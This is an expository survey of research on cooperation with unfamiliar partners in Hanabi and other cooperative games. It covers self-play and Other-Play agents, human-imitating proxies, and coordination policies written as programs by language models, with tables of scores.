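Agents that agree with each other often fail to cooperate with people and other kinds of agent. Some Hanabi agents average more than 24 points with partners from other runs of their own method, but only about half that with agents that imitate human players. The first evidence came from a small trial in 2020, in which a self-play agent that did well across seeds did badly with people.

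### Twenty club players

Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with a self-play bot and one with an Other-Play bot. The researchers alternated which bot came first and told the players nothing about either. Two different people played each shuffled deck, one with each bot, so neither bot got easier decks.

People averaged 9.15 points with the self-play bot and 15.75 with the Other-Play bot. They lost all three lives in 85% of games with the self-play bot and 45% with the Other-Play bot. The Other-Play bot scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three. If the bots were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur about four times in a thousand.

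This result was hard to predict from cross-play scores. The self-play bot was the released SAD agent, which averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed only in seed. The Other-Play bot came from a group that averaged 22.07 in cross-play. The gap was about one point between bots and 6.6 points with people, though the comparison is rough because the two groups differ in design.

The trial does not show how much of that difference came from Other-Play. The Other-Play bot was also trained on an auxiliary task, predicting which cards are playable, and Hu and colleagues do not say whether the self-play bot was. If it was not, the task may account for part of the difference.

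The score of 15.75 was not very high either. It includes points from games in which the team lost all its lives, and under the official rules the average could not have exceeded 13.75. Hu and colleagues mention a hand-written agent from 2017, designed to play with people, that averaged around 15 points with human partners.

Scores also don't measure what people think of their partner. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had people play with an Other-Play agent and with the hand-written SmartBot. The scores were similar, but people preferred SmartBot.

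### Partners that follow hand-written rules

Separate training runs of Rainbow learn nearly the same strategy, so it seemed a good candidate for playing with new partners. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (Canaan, Togelius and colleagues, 2020) tested whether that strategy also works with other kinds of agent. The researchers trained five Rainbow agents by self-play and paired them with seven hand-written programs from earlier research. Each pairing played 1,000 two-player games.

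The table leaves out two of the seven programs, which are bad on purpose and score zero even with copies of themselves. One makes random legal moves, and the other gives random hints and plays cards that have only a 25% chance of fitting. The remaining five follow simple priorities, such as playing a card that is certain to fit, discarding a useless one, or hinting at a playable one.

| Pairing | Average score |
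|---|---|
| Rainbow with a copy of itself | 18.55 |
| Rainbow with another Rainbow run | 18.80 |
| Hand-written program with a copy of itself | 14.57 |
| Hand-written program with a different one | 14.77 |
| Rainbow with a hand-written program | 5.87 |

Rainbow scored as well in cross-play as in self-play, yet it lost two thirds of its score when paired with the hand-written programs. Several people wrote these programs, but the programs played as well with each other as with themselves, probably because they rely mostly on the literal content of hints. Rainbow did best, at about 8 points, with the two programs that will play a card that has a 60% chance of being playable. Canaan and colleagues suggest that these two suit Rainbow's habit of hinting at playable cards.

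A learning agent could be trained to play well with most of the programs. Canaan and colleagues trained another Rainbow agent with a partner drawn at random from all seven programs in each game. It averaged 14.47 points with the five competent ones, almost as much as they score with copies of themselves. Rainbow has almost no memory, so the agent could hardly tell which program it was playing with. One policy could therefore suit all five, but self-play had not trained the other agents to find it.

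This agent averaged only 5.62 points with a copy of itself. An agent trained with just one of the cautious programs scored 11.01 points with that program but only 0.37 with its own copy. Canaan and colleagues suspect that it learned to read every hint as a signal to play, because its partner preferred to hint at playable cards. But it never learned to avoid giving misleading hints, because its partner never acted on incomplete information. An agent can therefore play well with a particular stranger without agreeing with its own copies.

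Other learning methods have the same problem. In *Any-Play*, Lucas and Allen (2022) paired agents trained by different methods and found that Other-Play and off-belief learning underperformed. Practice with the new partner may not solve this, because current methods for zero-shot coordination struggle to adapt to new partners, according to 2023 work by Nekoei and colleagues that Dizdarević and colleagues cite.

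### Imitations of human players

Trials with people are slow and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević and colleagues built human proxies for their 2025 challenge, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. They first trained networks to predict the moves in their collection of games from hanab.live. When these imitators played with copies of themselves, the two-player ones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player ones in 66% and 76%. A player that only imitates can fail in situations that its recorded games don't cover.

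The researchers then improved the imitators through self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from human play. The training loss was

(1 − λ) L_IPPO + λ D_KL(π_imitator ‖ π_proxy),

where L_IPPO is the usual loss for self-play with IPPO, and D_KL measures how far the proxy's move probabilities have moved from the imitator's. The weight λ was between 0.1 and 0.3. The proxies scored zero in fewer than 0.4% of games with their own copies. When the researchers set λ to zero, self-play led the agents away from human conventions, and they coordinated much worse with the proxies.

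Each method in the challenge played 1,000 games with the proxies under the official scoring rules. The table gives mean scores, with medians in brackets.

| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxies | 22.76 (23) | 20.86 (21) |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 (22) | not tested |
| Self-play followed by practice with an imitator | 19.41 (20) | 11.89 (12) |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 (16) | 11.55 (6) |
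| Other-Play | 13.91 (19) | 12.87 (18) |
| IPPO self-play | 10.16 (14) | 6.34 (0) |
| Imitation alone | 2.12 (0) | 3.31 (0) |

The imitators in this table learned from a small public sample of the games. Fictitious Co-Play trains one agent to play with many others, here 36 self-play agents each saved at four stages of training. These 144 partners did not prepare it well for human conventions. Other-Play's median of 19 is much higher than its mean, so many games went well while others scored zero. If the successful games averaged 20 points, about three in ten of all games must have scored zero.

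Chirra and colleagues later tested several agents with the same two-player proxies, and their results are the most direct evidence on the question about seeds. They also used the Will-Hanabi bot, a program from the Hanabi community, which they set to follow Level 1 of the H-Group conventions.

| Method | Own copy | Other runs | Human proxies | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO, usual entropy bonus | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
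| IPPO, high entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning with IPPO, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

The higher entropy bonus raised IPPO's score across runs by nearly 9 points but did not improve its score with the human proxies. That score fell from 13.60 to 11.64, which could be chance, since the first figure has a standard error of 1.54. The high-entropy runs learned conventions that work with one another but differ from those hanab.live players use. Similarly, the two versions of off-belief learning differ by less than a point across runs but by almost 5 points with the proxies.

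All four methods did badly with the Will-Hanabi bot. Its conventions are explicit rules, so it may misinterpret hints given in some other way. Once several methods score above 23 across runs, that score no longer shows which of them people could play with.

#### What a proxy can and cannot replace

A proxy can play enough games to make small differences measurable. In the 2020 trial, 20 games per bot gave a standard error of about 1.2 points. With the same spread of scores, 1,000 games would reduce it to about 0.17. Every method is also tested with the same partners, and the researchers keep the proxies on their own server so that nobody can train an agent against them.

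The proxies resemble the recorded players in several ways. In two-player games, a proxy's first choice matched the human move 63% of the time, and the human move was among its four most likely choices 95% of the time. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did and had roughly as much information about the cards they played. The match was weaker in three-player games, where the first choice was the human move 43% or 44% of the time.

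But the proxies represent one community, whose members have studied the H-Group conventions. The proxies may be poor substitutes for players like the club members of 2020. No recorded game has a score of zero, so the records seem to leave out games in which people lost all their lives. The proxies may therefore have been trained on few examples of how people behave when a partnership breaks down.

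Over several games, a person might also learn a partner's habits or stop trusting it, whereas a proxy responds to earlier moves within a game but retains nothing about its partner for the next one. Tests with proxies also can't measure which partner people prefer, so they would not reveal the result that Siu and colleagues found. Dizdarević and colleagues call play with real people the ultimate validation of their proxies and leave it to future work.

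### Programs that language models write

Agents trained from scratch start without conventions, but language models learn from human text, which might give separate models similar conventions for what a move means. Chirra and colleagues tested how well language models coordinate by having them write policies for Hanabi, Yokai and Overcooked V2 as programs.

In each run, a model was told to write a program that would play well with independently written partners. It had two hours to write the program and improve it by watching it play with copies of itself. Each run used a differently worded prompt and had no access to the internet or to other runs. The finished program then played without further help from the model.

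In nine-card Yokai, programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.5 points with copies of themselves and 7.3 with programs from other runs. Ordinary IPPO agents also scored 7.5 with their copies, but only 1.6 with agents from other runs. Programs written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 7.0 in both tests. Claude's programs averaged 6.9 with programs from other runs in the harder version, where players must remember the cards they have seen. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 in that version, though over only 25 games.

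In the six Overcooked V2 kitchens, Fable's programs averaged 185 points with their own copies and 176 with partners from other runs, while ordinary self-play agents averaged −17 with partners from other runs. Pairs of programs written by different companies' models outscored pairs from separate runs of the best earlier method in every version of Yokai and Overcooked V2 tested, although some of these mixed pairs scored lower than the programs did with their own copies.

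The programs show how some of this cooperation works. In one Yokai program, when the partner looks at two cards and places them side by side, Astra takes this as tentative evidence that their colours match. The program uses this guess to plan its moves, but ends the game only when more reliable evidence shows that every colour is connected. A partner with different habits can therefore mislead it for a while without causing it to end the game too early.

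During the game, some Overcooked programs learn what their partner's signals mean. One by Fable considers 17 possible explanations for where its partner stands and which way it faces, including that neither is a signal, and updates the probability of each explanation after every delivery. In some of Astra's programs, the cook who knows the recipe also changes its signals if the other cook adds the wrong ingredient. Such programs can start with different conventions and still learn to interpret each other's signals correctly.

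### When "natural" conventions clash

Earlier results with language models were much worse. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested models such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on nine small games. Some models chose each move themselves, and others wrote a program in a single attempt. The researchers told the models that they would play with independently developed partners, but the models still often relied on arbitrary conventions.

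One game was a version of the cat-and-dog game in which showing Bob the pet guarantees 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted in its written reasoning that either light code would be arbitrary, but still chose "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant dog. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually took the safe option of showing the pet.

Models that wrote programs often relied on alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" and "off" before "on". They still did not all use the same code, because some put "on" first while others treated off and on as 0 and 1. Alphabetical order can also depend on the language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

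A shared habit such as following alphabetical order can help or hurt coordination. In one small game with two equally good codes, alphabetical order led almost all the programs to choose the same one, so they scored more than they would have with the safe option. In a similar game with a single best code, a worse code came first alphabetically. Some programs chose by payoff and others by alphabetical order, so they coordinated less well.

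The same conflict appeared in a game where one lever had a slightly higher payoff than the others and another had a big red arrow on it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff. Similarly, a landmark helps people coordinate only if they all look for the same kind of landmark.

Chirra and colleagues attribute their better results to stronger models and to the chance to test and revise programs. GPT-6 Astra beat the best reinforcement learning method across runs in nine of ten environments even when it wrote each program in a single attempt, so the model accounts for much of the improvement. Revision also helped, raising the average score across runs above the first draft's in all 30 comparisons.

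The games differ too. The cat-and-dog game gives Bob only one signal and no chance to learn its meaning, while Yokai and Overcooked V2 give partners many moves to correct a misunderstanding. Chirra and colleagues did not repeat the cat-and-dog game. Newer models are not always better at it, since Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol chose to show the pet far less often than the older GPT-5.2 did.

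### Does common training data explain the agreement?

Shared training data probably helps, but it is not enough. Chirra and colleagues asked the same models to write Overcooked V2 programs that maximised only their score with their own copies. The more capable models then scored higher in self-play but had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. Their training data had not changed, so much of the agreement depended on asking for a policy that would work with unfamiliar partners.

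The researchers also checked whether the models had memorised the test kitchens. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six Overcooked V2 kitchens, but the Claude models named all of them. No model could draw any of the kitchens exactly. In two new kitchens, Astra's programs averaged 66 and 77 points when paired with programs from other runs, and 74 and 81 when paired with copies of themselves. IPPO agents scored 31 and 36 with agents from other runs, and 90 and 80 with copies of themselves.

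These checks make it unlikely that the models were reproducing known solutions, but they do not rule out shared habits. Two models could tend to list things from left to right, or to give the nearest job to the nearest cook, even if neither was trained on the test. Such habits would be equally helpful in new and familiar kitchens.

Programs from one trained model are also less independent than reinforcement learning agents from separate training runs, which start from different random weights. Pairing models from different companies is a stricter test, but those models have probably learned from much of the same text. A better test would compare models with little training text in common. Chirra and colleagues say that separating the effect of prior knowledge was beyond their study.

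### Conventions given in words

In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues could change the shared source directly. In some runs, they provided a written description of the H-Group's Level 1 conventions, with worked examples, and said that partners would follow it too. In other runs, they provided only the rules of the game. They also trained hybrid agents, which combine these programs with self-play. All scores below are for two-player games.

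| Policy | Own copy | Other runs | Human proxies | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, rules only | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, rules only | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid using Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
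| Hybrid using Fable's program | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

The description raised scores with the Will-Hanabi bot by 5 to 8 points, nearly to the 21.05 the bot scores with a copy of itself. It made little difference with the human proxies. The proxies learned from people who mix techniques from the whole H-Group collection, so a description of Level 1 alone may not match their play closely.

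The models could already recall much of what the description contained. In a separate quiz, four models earned 83% to 89% of the points for recalling the conventions, but only 42% to 75% for applying them to examples. The description may therefore have helped the models apply the conventions correctly. It also specified that their partners would use the same conventions, information the models otherwise lacked.

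Hayler and colleagues found a common failure among players without that assurance in a smaller version of Hanabi. The player receiving a hint assumed that the player giving it was following the H-Group's "Good Touch Principle", by which every hinted card should be useful to play, when that player was not. This fits Lewis's requirement of common knowledge well, because a player can know a convention perfectly and still lose a life by wrongly assuming that its partner is using it.

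A written convention also helps only if the model can turn it into a working program. The weaker GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 13.82 points with its own copies when it had only the rules, and 1.54 when it had the conventions too. In an earlier test by Dizdarević and colleagues, the language model DeepSeek-R1 chose each move itself in games with the human proxies. A description of the conventions raised its two-player average from 5.43 to 9.91, over only 100 games, but barely changed its three-player average.

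Even the best programs played Hanabi less well than trained neural networks, perhaps because it is hard to write out every inference that a long game allows. The hybrid agents get around this by learning through self-play while imitating a program. Their training loss is

L_hybrid = L_SP + λ L_CE,

where L_SP is the self-play loss and L_CE is large when the network gives a low probability to the move that the program would make. Chirra and colleagues used high-entropy IPPO for the self-play part and set λ to 0.2.

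The imitation term changes which conventions agents learn in self-play, while barely lowering their scores with each other. High-entropy IPPO alone averaged 24.48 points with its own copies and 11.64 with the human proxies. The hybrid based on Astra's program averaged 24.28 with its own copies and 21.75 with the proxies. The hybrid also averaged 21.97 with the Will-Hanabi bot, which is more than two copies of that bot score together.

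The hybrids also learned the finesse, the human technique of getting one card played by hinting at another. In three-player games, Chirra and colleagues counted the turns on which a simple finesse was possible. IPPO agents never tried one, and Astra's programs without the conventions tried one in fewer than 1% of cases. With the conventions, they started a finesse in 43% of cases and completed it in 32%. The hybrids based on the programs with conventions completed it in 45%, close to the Will-Hanabi bot's 48%.
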